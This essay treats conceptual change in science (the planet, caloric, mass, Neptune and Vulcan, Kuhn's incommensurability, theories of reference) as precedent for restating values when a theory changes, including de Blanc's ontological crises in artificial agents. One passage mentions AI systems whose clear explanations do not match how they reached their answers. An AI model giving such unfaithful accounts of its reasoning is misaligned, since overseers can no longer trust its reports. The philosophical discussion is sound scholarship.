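# Conceptual change in science and conceptual engineering as precedents for value translation

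## Values, concepts and the problem of translation

In the history and philosophy of science, conceptual change is what happens to a field's concepts when its theories change. Some concepts survive with a new meaning, as "mass" did when Einstein's physics replaced Newton's. Others split, and some are dropped, like the "phlogiston" that eighteenth-century chemists used to explain burning. Conceptual engineering is a younger branch of philosophy in which philosophers assess concepts and deliberately try to improve, replace or discard them. Both bear on values because people state their values using concepts. The goal of protecting endangered species, for example, is only as clear as the concept "species". If biologists revise that concept, someone has to restate the goal in the new terms, and this restatement is value translation.

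Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, an encyclopedia-style article, describes a woman who values warmth for its own sake. She wants the world outside her to be warm, not just to feel warm herself, much as people want their friends to be happy and not merely to look happy. She believes that heat is a fluid called caloric, so she says that what she values is caloric. Then she learns that there is no such fluid, and that a hot body is one whose particles move quickly and in disorder.

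Someone who valued caloric, and then learns that heat is the motion of particles, can conclude that what she valued never existed and stop caring. She can instead value whatever in the new physics most resembles caloric, perhaps electricity. Or she can return to the liking for warmth she had before she learned any theory of it, and attach that liking to the moving particles. The Arbital article favours this last option because a valuable thing can turn out to have parts. Learning more physics will not settle the choice, though, and the article concedes that once she has chosen any of these answers, she has no reason, by her own values, to switch.

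### Concepts, extensions and the word "planet"

A concept here is whatever a person uses to group things and reason about them together. A theory is a connected set of claims that explains how things behave. Its ontology is the kinds of thing, property and relation that exist if the theory is true.

The word "planet" shows how a change in ontology can change a term's extension, the set of things it applies to. Astronomers in the tradition of Ptolemy held that the Earth stands still at the centre of the cosmos. Their ontology included fixed stars, which keep their places relative to one another, and wandering stars, or planets, which do not. The planets were the Moon, Mercury, Venus, the Sun, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, so the extension of "planet" included the Sun but not the Earth. Copernicus put the Sun at the centre, which removed it from the extension and added the Earth. OpenStax's *The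 Birth of Modern Astronomy* gives the new list as Mercury, Venus, Earth, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* stresses that the meaning of "planet" changed along with the list of planets. In *Revolutions as Changes of World View*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) explains that astronomers kept the word but altered its meaning so that it would still mark a useful distinction in a sky they now saw differently.

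Reference is the relation between a term and the thing, kind or quantity it stands for. A name such as "Jupiter" stands for one body, so its reference and extension are nearly the same. They differ for a kind term, which is a word for a category of things that people take to share a nature. "Gold" refers to a kind of stuff, while its extension is all the pieces of that stuff, most of which nobody has ever seen. *Natural Kinds* (Brzović 2018) gives fundamental particles, chemical elements and biological species as the standard examples of such categories. It is much less clear whether planets belong on that list. Reference matters for the woman who valued caloric, because people can talk about a real thing while holding false beliefs about it. She may have been referring to the motion of particles all along, or to nothing.

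*Moons Are Planets* (Metzger, Grundy and colleagues, 2021) reviews the astronomical literature in five languages and finds that converts to Copernicus did not say, as Kuhn imagined one saying, that they had once taken the Moon for a planet but were mistaken. Astronomers went on calling moons planets into the 1920s. Galileo announced in 1610 that he had found four planets circling Jupiter, Huygens and Cassini called the moons of Saturn planets, and Herschel did the same for those of Uranus. Galileo had a reason to put the Moon and the Earth in one class, because his argument that the Earth moves depended on it. He argued that the Moon has a changing, Earth-like surface and shines only by reflected light, that the other planets are bodies of the same sort, and that the Earth, being like them, moves as they do.

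Metzger and colleagues have a stake in the question, since they are planetary scientists who want their field to reject the International Astronomical Union's 2006 definition of a planet, which excludes moons. The old phrase "secondary planet" also suggests that astronomers did distinguish moons from other planets. Still, the quotations are clear enough to count against Kuhn on this point. They also show that the move to a Sun-centred system did not by itself settle which bodies counted as planets, since the Moon remains a planet if bodies are grouped by what they are like, but not if they are grouped by what they orbit.

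The 2006 definition of a planet requires that it orbit the Sun, be massive enough to be nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. A footnote then lists the eight planets by name. A person could likewise state a value as a requirement or as a list. A list of cherished things survives a change of theory fairly well, but it doesn't cover anything discovered later. A requirement can be applied to new cases, but it fails if its terms turn out to describe nothing.

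### De Blanc's formulation

De Blanc (2011) stated the problem mathematically in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. The paper is about artificial agents, but the set-up fits any agent with a model of the world and a goal stated in terms of that model. Let O₀ be the set of states the world can be in according to the old model, and let U be a value function that assigns a number to each of them. The agent then comes to believe a new model with a different set of states, O₁. Because U accepts only old states as inputs, it cannot assign values to the new ones. De Blanc's example is an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature, where its model defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not among the basic objects, its goal no longer refers to anything in its model.

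Defining U on the agent's own sensations, which do not change when the model does, would avoid the difficulty. De Blanc rejects this because an agent's designer wants it to change the world, and sensations are only a proxy. The woman who values warmth would reject it too, since she wants more than to feel warm.

De Blanc proposes a map φ from each new state x to an old state φ(x). The value of x is then U(φ(x)), the value of the corresponding old state. The map goes from new states to old ones because U is defined only on old states. De Blanc also lets φ be uncertain, returning probabilities over several old states, in which case the value of x is the average of their values weighted by those probabilities.

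The hard part is choosing φ. De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how anyone labels the states, and to be close to one-to-one when the models are nearly the same. De Blanc's program searches for φ together with a second map from old states to new ones. To score the pair, it starts in a new state, translates it into the old model, takes an action there, translates the result back, and measures how far this is from what the new model predicts. It then does the same in the other direction, and compares what the two models predict the agent will sense.

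A small example shows where this approach fails. Suppose the old model of a room has two states, Cold and Warm, with U(Cold) = 0 and U(Warm) = 1. The new model adds a state between them, Tepid. In both models, the owner can heat or cool the room by one step. Cold and Warm match their old counterparts, but Tepid has none. Map A sends it to Cold, and map B sends it to Warm.

| New state x | φ under map A | Value under A | φ under map B | Value under B |
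|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | Cold | 0 | Cold | 0 |
| Tepid | Cold | 0 | Warm | 1 |
| Warm | Warm | 1 | Warm | 1 |

Suppose the owner must choose between a room that is certainly tepid and a coin toss between a warm room and a cold one. The toss has an expected value of ½ under either map. The tepid room is worth 0 under A, so the owner should take the toss, but it is worth 1 under B, so the owner should take the tepid room.

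Nothing in the models favours either map. Swapping warm with cold and heating with cooling throughout leaves each model unchanged but turns map A into map B. So any score that depends only on structure and treats the two actions alike, as de Blanc's does, has to rate the maps equally, assuming that the owner senses both ends equally well. An uncertain map that sends Tepid to Cold or Warm with probability ½ each gives Tepid a value of ½ and makes the owner indifferent between the two offers. This is a third set of preferences, no more faithful to the old one than those given by map A or map B. Tepid's position between cold and warm would justify the value of ½ only if value should rise smoothly with temperature, and a U with only two inputs contains no such assumption.

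De Blanc's own worked example avoids this problem. An agent believes that it is in a corridor of four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then learns that there are five. The best map from ten runs of the search matched the ends to the ends and split the new middle place almost evenly (0.503 to 0.496) between the two old inner places. The agent still goes to the right-hand end, as one would expect, and the split does no harm because both old inner places were worth 0. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four places, the same map would have given the new middle place a value of about ½, which would be no better justified than the compromise for Tepid.

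Tepid lies on a scale between the old states, but some new distinctions have no such scale. Arbital gives the example of someone who valued "warmth" as one thing, lumping together the heat of chili peppers and the heat of a fireplace, and who then learns that they are different. If "chili" replaces "Tepid", the table of values stays the same, but there is no longer a scale to appeal to. The question is then whether this person cared about a sensation or about a condition of the world. There may never have been a fact about that, since both answers led to the same verdicts before the discovery.

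*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a similar point about AI systems. Suppose developers train a system to value "transparency" when this means giving clear explanations of its reasoning. Later systems can give clear explanations that do not match how they reached their answers. Clarity and accuracy then become separate concepts, and the original training did not choose between them because nobody had drawn the distinction. The paper holds that retraining on fresh human preferences will not help, because people state those preferences in the old vocabulary. That seems too strong, since people who have learned the distinction can state preferences that use it. It is harder to decide which of the new concepts the original training should count as having targeted.

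### Inferring the concepts behind a goal

Translating a person's values also requires knowing which concepts that person was using, and people seldom say. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) studies how observers deal with this. Programs that infer what someone wants from what they do usually assume that the person plans well and understands the situation correctly. A program that makes these assumptions and sees a pedestrian standing in a bike lane may conclude that the pedestrian wants to be hit by a bicycle, when the pedestrian has not noticed the lane.

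The experiment used mazes with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Large blue blocks stood in the way, but some contained "notches", lighter squares that a walker could pass through. The researchers simulated four walkers, one for each combination of preferred goal and whether the walker knew about notches, and sent each through three mazes. They showed the recorded paths to 100 people, who judged which goal each walker preferred and whether it knew about notches. One walker preferred pink but did not know about notches, so it could reach pink in only one maze and went to yellow in the other two. Seventy per cent of participants still inferred that it preferred pink, compared with the 98 or 99 per cent who correctly inferred the preference of each of the other walkers. A program that inferred only preferences concluded with confidence that this walker preferred yellow, while a program that inferred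 preferences and awareness of notches together correctly inferred that it preferred pink.

So people can allow for another person's concepts when they work out what that person wants. It is less certain how readily they do this unprompted, because the instructions told participants that some walkers might overlook notches and that everyone heads for their favourite goal if they think they can reach it. The walkers also had a simpler problem than the woman who valued caloric, because they lacked a distinction that the observers had, whereas her goal was based on a false theory.

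Behaviour may also reveal least when the stakes are highest. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated drivers who habitually overlooked certain objects, then tried to infer those habits from the driving. Their method worked well for a habit of ignoring traffic cones, but much less well for a habit of ignoring parked cars. Hitting a parked car is so serious that a driver who plans at all will usually attend to parked cars, whatever the habit.

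### Why look to the history of science

De Blanc's paper ends with the remark that people also go through ontological crises, and that it would help to know how they reinterpret their values when they do. There is little direct evidence on that, but scientists have carried concepts from one theory to another many times and left records of this.

Many of these changes are finished. No working physicist uses caloric, so a historian can trace where each use of the old concept ended up, which nobody can do for a value still under dispute. The changes are also well documented, and this matters because participants' own summaries are unreliable. Kuhn observed that converts to a new theory tend to say they used to be mistaken, which hides any shift in what their words meant. Metzger and colleagues could correct Kuhn's own example because the astronomers' books survive. The results can also be checked.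 A revised concept of "planet" belongs to a theory that predicts where lights will appear in the sky, so astronomers can find out whether the revision served them well.

Conceptual change in science is an imperfect precedent, even in the case of "planet". Astronomers still argue over whether moons count, more than four centuries after Galileo's announcement and two decades after a vote meant to settle it. Scientists can check a new concept by its predictions, but values most obviously lack this check. If a woman who valued caloric, the fluid once thought to be heat, comes to value moving particles instead, no observation will show her that she should have chosen differently.

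## Incommensurability: how meanings change together when a theory is replaced

Someone who wants to carry an old goal into a new theory needs a vocabulary that can express both the old claims and the new ones. In 1962 Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, and Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher, argued separately that successive theories may have no such vocabulary. Both called such theories "incommensurable", a word from geometry. No unit of length fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square. Anyone can still compare the two lengths to any precision, and Kuhn later complained that his readers had overlooked this.

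### What Kuhn and Feyerabend claimed in 1962

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn applied the term "incommensurability" to whole paradigms. A paradigm, in his sense, is a scientific achievement that a community treats as a model, along with the problems, methods and standards that come with it. He held that scientists with different paradigms disagree about which problems a theory must solve, use shared words in different senses, and see different things in the same object. For example, an Aristotelian saw a body in constrained fall where a Newtonian sees a pendulum. Kuhn also wrote that such scientists work in different worlds, though he admitted that he could not explain this further.

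Feyerabend's claim was about logic. He called two theories incommensurable if no consequence of one could agree with or contradict any consequence of the other. He was arguing against the view that a good new theory explains its predecessor by entailing it, as relativity supposedly entails Newton's laws for slow-moving bodies. Words must keep the same meaning throughout a valid deduction, but Feyerabend held that "mass", "length" and "time" change meaning between Newton and Einstein, just as "temperature" does when physicists explain heat in terms of molecules.

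One of his examples, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is the sentence "The ball fell down". To an Aristotelian it means that the ball's impetus pushed it towards its natural place, and to a Newtonian that gravity pulled it towards the Earth's centre of mass. By this reasoning, "The ball fell down" and "The ball did not fall down" do not contradict each other if they come from rival theories. That is hard to believe, because both physicists can see whether the ball is on the floor and could settle a bet about it without agreeing on why things fall.

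Feyerabend limited the claim of incommensurability to universal theories, which bear on everything that exists. He did not count the move from Ptolemy's astronomy to Copernicus's as a case, because a theory of the planets is not universal. Kuhn treated it as a model case. But in Kuhn's version, at least as he later explained it, many sentences keep their meaning when the theory changes. Ptolemaic and Copernican astronomers meant different things by "planet", yet they could check their predictions of where a light would appear by looking at the same sky.

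Neither man thought that scientists choose between such theories blindly. Feyerabend's example of a fair test was Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid. Scientists had long known of it without counting it against the classical theory of heat. It became evidence against that theory only after Einstein used the rival theory, that heat is the motion of molecules, to predict the statistical pattern of the jitter. On Eric Oberheim's 2024 reading, Feyerabend meant this as a criticism of Karl Popper, who thought a new theory could refute an old one only by contradicting one of its predictions.

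### From whole paradigms to small groups of words

If two theories share no meanings, they do not disagree about anything, so it is unclear why scientists must choose between them. Sankey calls this the rivalry objection in *Incommensurability and Theory Change*. Kuhn avoided most of this objection by narrowing his claim. Sankey (1993) recounts in *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability* that around 1970 Kuhn dropped observation and method from the definition and kept only the failure of translation. By 1983 Kuhn was writing that most words mean the same in both theories, and that translation fails only for a small group of terms defined through one another. He said he had meant this all along, though most readers had not understood the 1962 book that way.

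Sankey points out that a change of meaning does not by itself prevent translation, because a language that lacks a word can use a phrase instead. The Greek word that translators of Aristotle render as "motion" covered growth and alteration as well as movement from place to place, and "change between two end points" is a fair English gloss for it. Kuhn thought the difficulty lay in claims that use several such words at once, such as the passages in which modern readers find Aristotle denying that there can be a void.

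Kuhn later explained why some groups of words resist translation with a rule about kind terms, the no-overlap principle. Under this rule, two kind terms can apply to the same thing only if one kind contains the other, so something can be both a dog and an animal but not both a dog and a cat. Each kind term brings expectations about how its members behave, and a thing that belonged to two rival kinds would be subject to two conflicting sets of laws. An astronomer therefore could not simply add Copernicus's "planet" to Ptolemy's vocabulary, because the Sun would be a planet in one sense and not in the other.

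The platypus is an example of the rule within a single science. Mladenovic (2022), in the *Editor's Introduction* to *The Last Writings of Thomas S. Kuhn*, describes how it confused European naturalists in the eighteenth century. It had fur and fed its young on milk, but it also had a beak and laid eggs, and some suspected a hoax. Biologists now call it a mammal, but on Kuhn's account they could do so only by changing what counts as a mammal.

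Kuhn's rule that two kinds cannot overlap unless one contains the other looks too strict for some sciences. Most enzymes are proteins, but some are made of RNA, and many proteins are not enzymes, yet biochemists use both words without confusion. Kuhn could answer that "enzyme" sorts molecules by what they do and "protein" by what they are made of, so the terms belong to different classifications. That would save the rule, but scientists could then keep both an old term and a new one that overlaps it whenever the two sort things for different purposes.

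### Learning "force" and "mass" together

"Mass" and "force" fit the rule badly because they have no contrasting terms, as "dog" has "cat". Kuhn called such terms singletons, and Mladenovic reports that Kuhn was still unsure when he died whether the rule covered all of them. His argument that they cannot be translated one at a time depends instead on how students learn them, which he describes in detail in *Dubbing and Redubbing*.

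A student has to accept several laws to learn the word "force". The student already has words for bodies, places, times, speeds and accelerations, none of which requires Newton's theory. The teacher points to examples such as a stretched spring or a heavy body, and uses Newton's first law to explain that steady motion in a straight line needs no force. To measure forces, the student uses a spring balance. This relies on Hooke's law, that a spring stretches in proportion to the force on it, and on Newton's third law, that the spring pulls the weight as hard as the weight pulls the spring.

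One can then introduce "mass" through acceleration or gravity. Suppose a spring balance pulls a trolley along a frictionless track with a force of 6 newtons, and the trolley accelerates at 2 metres per second per second.

- **Through acceleration.** The teacher lays down the second law, *F = ma*, as part of what "mass" means. The trolley's mass is therefore 6 ÷ 2 = 3 kilograms. This measurement cannot refute the law, because the law produced the figure. The student then hangs the trolley from the balance, reads 29.4 newtons, and finds that other bodies also weigh 9.8 newtons for each kilogram. That weight is proportional to mass, as the law of gravitation implies, is a discovery.
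- **Through gravity.** The teacher lays down the law of gravitation, *F = Gm₁m₂/r²*, where *m₁* and *m₂* are the masses of two bodies, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The balance reads 29.4 newtons for the trolley and 9.8 for a standard kilogram in the same place, so the trolley's mass is 3 kilograms. The student then pulls it with 6 newtons, measures an acceleration of 2, repeats this with other bodies, and discovers that *F = ma*.

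Both students end up with the same masses and the same laws. They differ only over which law an experiment could have overturned, and nobody notices this difference in ordinary work.

The difference matters when a prediction fails. Suppose the Moon's perigee, the point of its orbit nearest the Earth, does not move as Newton's theory predicts. Scientists who learned "mass" through acceleration can propose changing the law of gravity but not the second law, because the second law fixes what they mean by "mass". Those who learned it through gravity can propose changing the second law but not the law of gravity. If neither change works and both laws must be abandoned, nobody can say in Newtonian terms what has gone wrong. Kuhn concludes that in this vocabulary the sentence "Newton's second law and the law of gravity are both false" is itself false because of what "force" and "mass" mean, though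 it is not false by definition.

Einstein's physics changed both laws. Some of its equations look like corrected versions of them, but the symbols no longer apply to the world in the same way. For instance, Newtonian mass is conserved, while Einstein's can turn into energy. Replacing only "mass" with Einstein's term leaves "force" and "weight" tied to laws that the new mass does not obey, and replacing all three terms at once states Einstein's theory instead of translating Newton's. Physicists before and after Einstein may still have been referring to the same quantity, but Kuhn's argument about learning does not settle whether they were.

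The argument works best for an imaginary student who learns by only one route. Kuhn conceded that real students learn from a mixture of examples, so scientists can revise one law while the other examples keep the meanings of the terms stable. He thought there was no yes-or-no answer to how many laws can go before the words lose their meaning, just as there is none to whether one could play chess without the queen. Untranslatability therefore comes in degrees, and a theory can change a good deal before its terms stop carrying over.

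The meanings of value words may also depend on one another. Mladenovic reports that Kuhn counted goodness and money among the concepts that people learn through their relations to other concepts within a practice. If he was right, someone translating "generous" for a very different society would also have to account for "own", "owe" and "deserve".

### Translating a vocabulary and learning one

Kuhn held that people today can understand Newton and Aristotle even if nobody can translate their vocabulary, because learning a language is different from translating it. By translation he meant following a manual that lists, for each context, which words of one language can replace which words of the other without turning a truth into a falsehood. Learning a language needs no such manual. A child learns a first language from examples and correction, with no earlier language to translate it into,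 and a historian can learn Aristotle's physics in much the same way.

Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that the idea of untranslatable conceptual schemes defeats itself. He remarked that Kuhn was brilliant at describing how things were before a revolution in the language we have used since. Hilary Putnam similarly objected that it is incoherent to call Galileo's notions incommensurable with ours and then describe them at length.

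Davidson also argued against the possibility of a language that we could not translate at all. To count as expressing a rival conceptual scheme, its sentences would have to be mostly true. But we understand what it is for a foreign sentence to be true only by translating it, that is, by matching it with a sentence of our own that states when it is true. So we cannot make sense of a language whose sentences are largely true but untranslatable.

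Davidson's argument has little force against Kuhn's later view, because Davidson allowed that we can make sense of local breakdowns in translation when translation generally succeeds, and by 1983 Kuhn was claiming only local breakdowns. Sankey adds that the old and new vocabularies both belong to one natural language. A historian can therefore use ordinary English to explain why an old term has no equivalent in the new theory.

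Kuhn answered the complaint about his own descriptions by saying that a bilingual need not be a translator. When he explained an old theory in English, he was teaching readers some of its vocabulary, not replacing it with theirs. He added that speakers must keep the old words apart and always know which set they are using. A physicist who put Newton's "mass" and Einstein's into the same calculation would get nonsense. One may still want to call a long and successful explanation a translation, and to that extent the dispute is about a word. But such an explanation cannot replace the old term in a sentence, or in a statement of what somebody wants. A physicist who has mastered the caloric theory can therefore know exactly what the woman who valued caloric was asking for without knowing what to give her.

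Davidson's argument about partial failure of translation is harder to answer. Suppose a ketch sails past and a friend calls it a yawl, a similar boat with its second mast further back. The friend may have misjudged the mast, or may use "yawl" for what others call a ketch. We decide by assuming that other people are right about most things and choosing the reading that makes better sense of them. But Davidson argues that no general principle can force us to attribute a difference to concepts rather than beliefs. Similarly, if someone's goals sound different after she accepts a new theory, there may be no way to tell whether she wants something new or is describing the same goal in new words.

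Kuhn did not think translators between theories should give up. He compared them to translators of literature, who have to decide which aspects of a sentence are most important to preserve. Responsible translators can decide differently, and none of them is simply right. Someone deciding whether a tepid room counts as warm or cold is in the same position, since either choice preserves something of the old preference.

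Kuhn's last writings suggest that the gap is rarely so wide for the people living through a change. Mladenovic explains that Kuhn came to distinguish their point of view from the historian's. Scientists on either side of a dispute have had the same training, recognise the same difficulties and can follow each other's arguments, and they change their vocabulary a little at a time. The historian, comparing texts from centuries apart, sees a sudden break. So a person might restate a goal in many small steps, each of which seems faithful, and end up with a goal her earlier self would not recognise.

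### Lost problems and changed standards

A new vocabulary can also remove questions. Followers of Aristotle and Descartes expected any theory of mechanics to explain what makes pieces of matter attract one another, and at first many rejected Newton's theory because it did not. According to Kuhn, once physicists accepted the theory, they stopped treating this as a scientific question until general relativity offered an answer. Philosophers call such cases Kuhn loss. Although this loss was temporary, a lost question may never return. No restatement in the new theory's terms would satisfy someone who cared about such a question.

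Standards for judging theories can also shift. In 1962 Kuhn wrote that no standard for choosing a paradigm is higher than the agreement of the scientific community, and critics took this to mean that the choice was not rational. He later described a list of largely stable standards, including accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He said these guide scientists as values do, rather than dictating a choice as rules would. Sankey shows how people who share the list can still disagree. One scientist may take "simple" to mean easy to use, while another takes it to mean free of complications. Or both may agree that one theory is simpler and the other more accurate, but weigh simplicity and accuracy differently.

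This claim is more modest and more believable. It leaves room for reasonable disagreement without making the choice between theories arbitrary, since a theory that did worse on every standard would have no reasonable defenders. People who have to restate their moral or personal goals have no comparable list of standards that everyone accepts.

### Drawing the change as a diagram

Kuhn described conceptual change mostly in terms of discontinuity, and other philosophers have looked for a notation that also shows what stays the same. Gouvêa and Brigandt's *Conceptual Change* describes how Hanne Andersen, Peter Barker and Xiang Chen borrowed frames from psychology for their 2006 book *The Cognitive Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. A frame breaks a concept into attributes, such as colour, and their possible values, such as red or green. It also includes constraints, by which one value requires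 or excludes another. The three argue that these "dynamic frames" can represent a clear-cut change of concept without running into incommensurability, and they apply the method to several concepts, including a planet's orbit.

In Kuhn's account, chemists in 1750 regarded water as an element and liquidity as essential to it. They could not describe a liquid as changing state while remaining the same chemical kind. The modern view that one substance can be solid, liquid or gas dates from the 1780s.

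The 1750 frame for "water" has two attributes, composition and state. The value for composition is "element". The possible values for state are "solid", "liquid" and "gas", but only a liquid sample counts as water. The modern frame keeps both attributes, changes the composition to "hydrogen and oxygen", and counts a sample in any of the three states as water.

| | Frame for 1750 | Modern frame |
|---|---|---|
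| Composition | Element | Hydrogen and oxygen |
| State | Liquid only | Solid, liquid or gas |
| Does ice count? | No | Yes |

Both pages have the same attributes, and "state" has the same three possible values, so we can describe in modern terms what the old word referred to. Apart from marginal cases, it referred to whatever was both "hydrogen and oxygen" and "liquid". Kuhn accepts this description. But it does not convey the old belief that freezing turns water into another chemical kind. It also does not settle what to do for someone in 1750 who wanted a village to have a store of water, and whose heirs have a cellar full of ice. The diagram shows that the answer depends on whether the liquid state mattered to her. It probably did if she wanted people to have something to drink that afternoon, but probably not if she wanted a supply for the summer.

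Peter Gärdenfors and Frank Zenker describe theory change geometrically. In Gärdenfors's conceptual spaces, a concept is a region in a space whose dimensions are qualities that vary by degree, as colours vary in hue, brightness and saturation. Gärdenfors and Zenker rank changes to a theory from mild to severe: adding or dropping a special law, changing how a dimension is measured, changing how much it matters, changing whether two dimensions can vary independently, and adding or removing a dimension. In the move from Newton to Einstein, space and time remain as dimensions but are no longer independent, because the time between two events depends on the motion of whoever measures it.

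These methods make some revolutions look less abrupt by breaking one large change into smaller ones that a reader can follow. However, whoever draws the diagram has to decide that an attribute or dimension in the old theory is the same as one in the new. That is easy to defend for "liquid", since chemists in 1750 and today would agree on which jars contain liquids. It is much harder for "time", because Kuhn held that the most important change of vocabulary between Newton and Einstein was in the words for space and time.

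## Reference: holding on to the same thing under a new theory

Kuhn's argument was about what words mean, but a word can change its meaning and still refer to the same thing. If "caloric" referred to the motion of particles all along, then the woman who valued caloric was mistaken only about what it was like. Philosophers who think science is more continuous than Kuhn allowed have often argued this way, because two theories about the same thing can disagree about it. They need an account of what makes a term refer that gives the right answer where the history is clear.

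In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier explained irregularities in the motion of Uranus by supposing that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and observers in Berlin found Neptune close to where he had told them to look. In 1859 he tried the same explanation on Mercury, whose orbit turns by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers named the supposed planet Vulcan, but no sighting of it held up, and Einstein's theory of gravity later explained the extra motion without it. The name "Vulcan" therefore referred to nothing, but Le Verrier was referring to Neptune even though he put it about 36 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, when the true figure is 30.

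### The causal account

In the 1970s Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that speakers can often refer to a thing even when they are badly mistaken about it. On an older view, a term refers to whatever fits the description its users have in mind, so a false belief can leave the term referring to nothing, and a revised belief can make it refer to something new. On Kripke and Putnam's account, someone attaches a word to a thing through some contact with it, such as pointing at it, and later speakers pick up the word intending to use it for the same thing. If nobody can point to the thing, a speaker can attach the word to whatever causes some observed effect. Some philosophers have treated moral words such as "good" in this way.

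Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, supported the account with an imaginary planet, Twin Earth, where everything appears just as it does here. The liquid its inhabitants call "water" looks and tastes like ours but is a different compound, XYZ. Putnam concluded that their word and ours differ in meaning, because ours applies to the stuff we have here, whatever its users know about chemistry.

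Norton (2017), in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, objects that the liquid in Putnam's story could not exist, because chemistry has a small stock of elements and no combination of them except H₂O has all of water's measurable properties. This is a fair objection to the story, but Putnam needs only two substances that people mistake for one another when they can't test them, and people have often mistaken iron pyrites for gold.

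Ordinary speakers seem to share Putnam's verdict only in part. In four experiments on Twin Earth cases, reported in *Water Is and Is Not H₂O* (2020), Kevin Tobia, George Newman and Joshua Knobe found that people tended to think the liquid was water in one sense but not in another. They concluded that people use two tests for belonging to a natural kind, one based on a thing's deeper causal nature and the other on how it looks and behaves. These are judgements about a made-up case, and they may not predict what a community does with a word over decades. If they are typical, though, a discovery about composition does not settle whether to keep using the old word, since XYZ would still satisfy a thirsty traveller on Twin Earth, though not a chemist who needs H₂O.

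The causal account has more serious trouble with terms for things that nobody has observed. Suppose Le Verrier used "Vulcan" for whatever was turning Mercury's orbit. According to Einstein's theory, the cause is the curvature of space and time near the Sun. On the causal account, "Vulcan" would then refer to that curvature, and Le Verrier's only mistake would be thinking it was a planet, which nobody accepts. *How Theoretical Terms Effectively Refer* (Rivat 2025) explains that the problem is general, because any observed phenomenon presumably has some cause, so a term introduced for that cause can hardly fail to refer.

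Contact with a thing also leaves open which aspect of it a word refers to. A person who points at a cat and says "cat" might be naming cats, furry things or living things. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as". Norton adds that nobody can pick out temperature by pointing at a hot oven. One has to point to a thermometer and explain the theory behind it, which brings descriptions back in. Brigandt (2005), in *Reference Determination and Conceptual Change*, argues that the causal account is incomplete even for "homology", a kind term in biology, and that adding descriptions does not fully repair it. Homology is the relation between structures, such as a human arm and a bat's wing, that descend from one ancestral structure.

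### Defining a term by its role

David Lewis kept the descriptions but made them precise. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), he assumed that a new theory introduces some new terms and that we already understand all its other words. He wrote the theory as one long sentence and replaced each new term with a variable. He called a set of things a realization of the theory if the sentence is true when the variables stand for those things. If there is exactly one realization, the new terms name its members, but if there is none, or more than one, they name nothing.

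Le Verrier's theory of the planet beyond Uranus, much shortened and using the name it later received, has one new term:

1. Neptune is a planet that orbits the Sun beyond Uranus.
2. Neptune's pull causes the irregularities in the motion of Uranus.
3. Neptune's average distance from the Sun is about 36 times the Earth's.

After replacing "Neptune" with *x*, we check whether exactly one thing satisfies all three clauses. Nothing does, because the planet that the Berlin observers saw is only 30 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. By the strict rule, "Neptune" therefore names nothing.

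Lewis anticipated this by allowing that a thing which does not quite realize a theory may come near enough to count. He suggested treating a slightly weaker theory as the one that defines the term. Here the weaker theory keeps the clauses about the orbit and the pull. Only one body satisfies both, so "Neptune" names it, and the distance of 36 astronomical units becomes a false belief about Neptune rather than part of the definition.

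The more we weaken a theory, the greater the risk that several things satisfy it. If we also dropped the clause about the pull, "a planet beyond Uranus" would fit Neptune and, for anyone who counts it as a planet, Pluto. Lewis would then hold that the term names nothing, because any choice between them would be arbitrary. Strengthening the theory reduces this risk but makes it more likely that nothing satisfies it.

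Lewis's rule handles Vulcan better than the causal account does. The curvature of spacetime rotates Mercury's orbit, as Vulcan was supposed to, but it is not a planet and does not orbit the Sun, so it comes nowhere near satisfying the theory of Vulcan. Lewis's own example of a theory that fails in this way is the phlogiston theory of burning.

He did not say how near is near enough. In *Theory-Dependent Terms*, Papineau (1996) says the main puzzle about such definitions is that nothing seems to decide which of a theory's assumptions belong to the definition. He thinks this does no harm in most cases, because it usually makes no difference to what the term refers to. For example, one astronomer might define "Neptune" by the planet's pull alone, another by its pull and its orbit, and a third by its place in the sky in September 1846, and all of them would be talking about the same planet. This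 vagueness matters only when different versions of the definition pick out different things.

### Mixed accounts and the range of a theory

Stathis Psillos combined the two approaches. On his account, a term refers to a thing if speakers use the term for the cause of certain phenomena and the thing fits the core description the theory uses to explain them. That description must include the properties of the thing that are essential to the explanation. "Vulcan" meets the causal condition but not the descriptive one, so the account correctly implies that it refers to nothing.

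Rivat argues that Psillos's conditions are too easy to meet in some cases and too hard in others. Psillos held that "luminiferous ether", the nineteenth-century name for the medium thought to carry light, referred to the electromagnetic field, because both carry light at a finite speed and store its energy. But Maxwell's ether was mechanical and made of molecules, and the field is not. If the molecules do not matter, the remaining description also fits quite different things, including a collection of photons. For "gravity", the conditions are too hard to meet. Newton's gravity is a force that acts instantly at a distance, while in Einstein's theory the effects of gravity travel at a finite speed. The descriptions conflict, yet near the Earth it seems right to count Newton's term as referring to something.

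The causal part of the account also leaves open the scale of the thing a term refers to. When Galileo wrote of the "heaviness" that makes bodies fall, he might have been referring to a property of the falling body, a force between the body and the Earth, the curvature of space and time, or a swarm of gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity.

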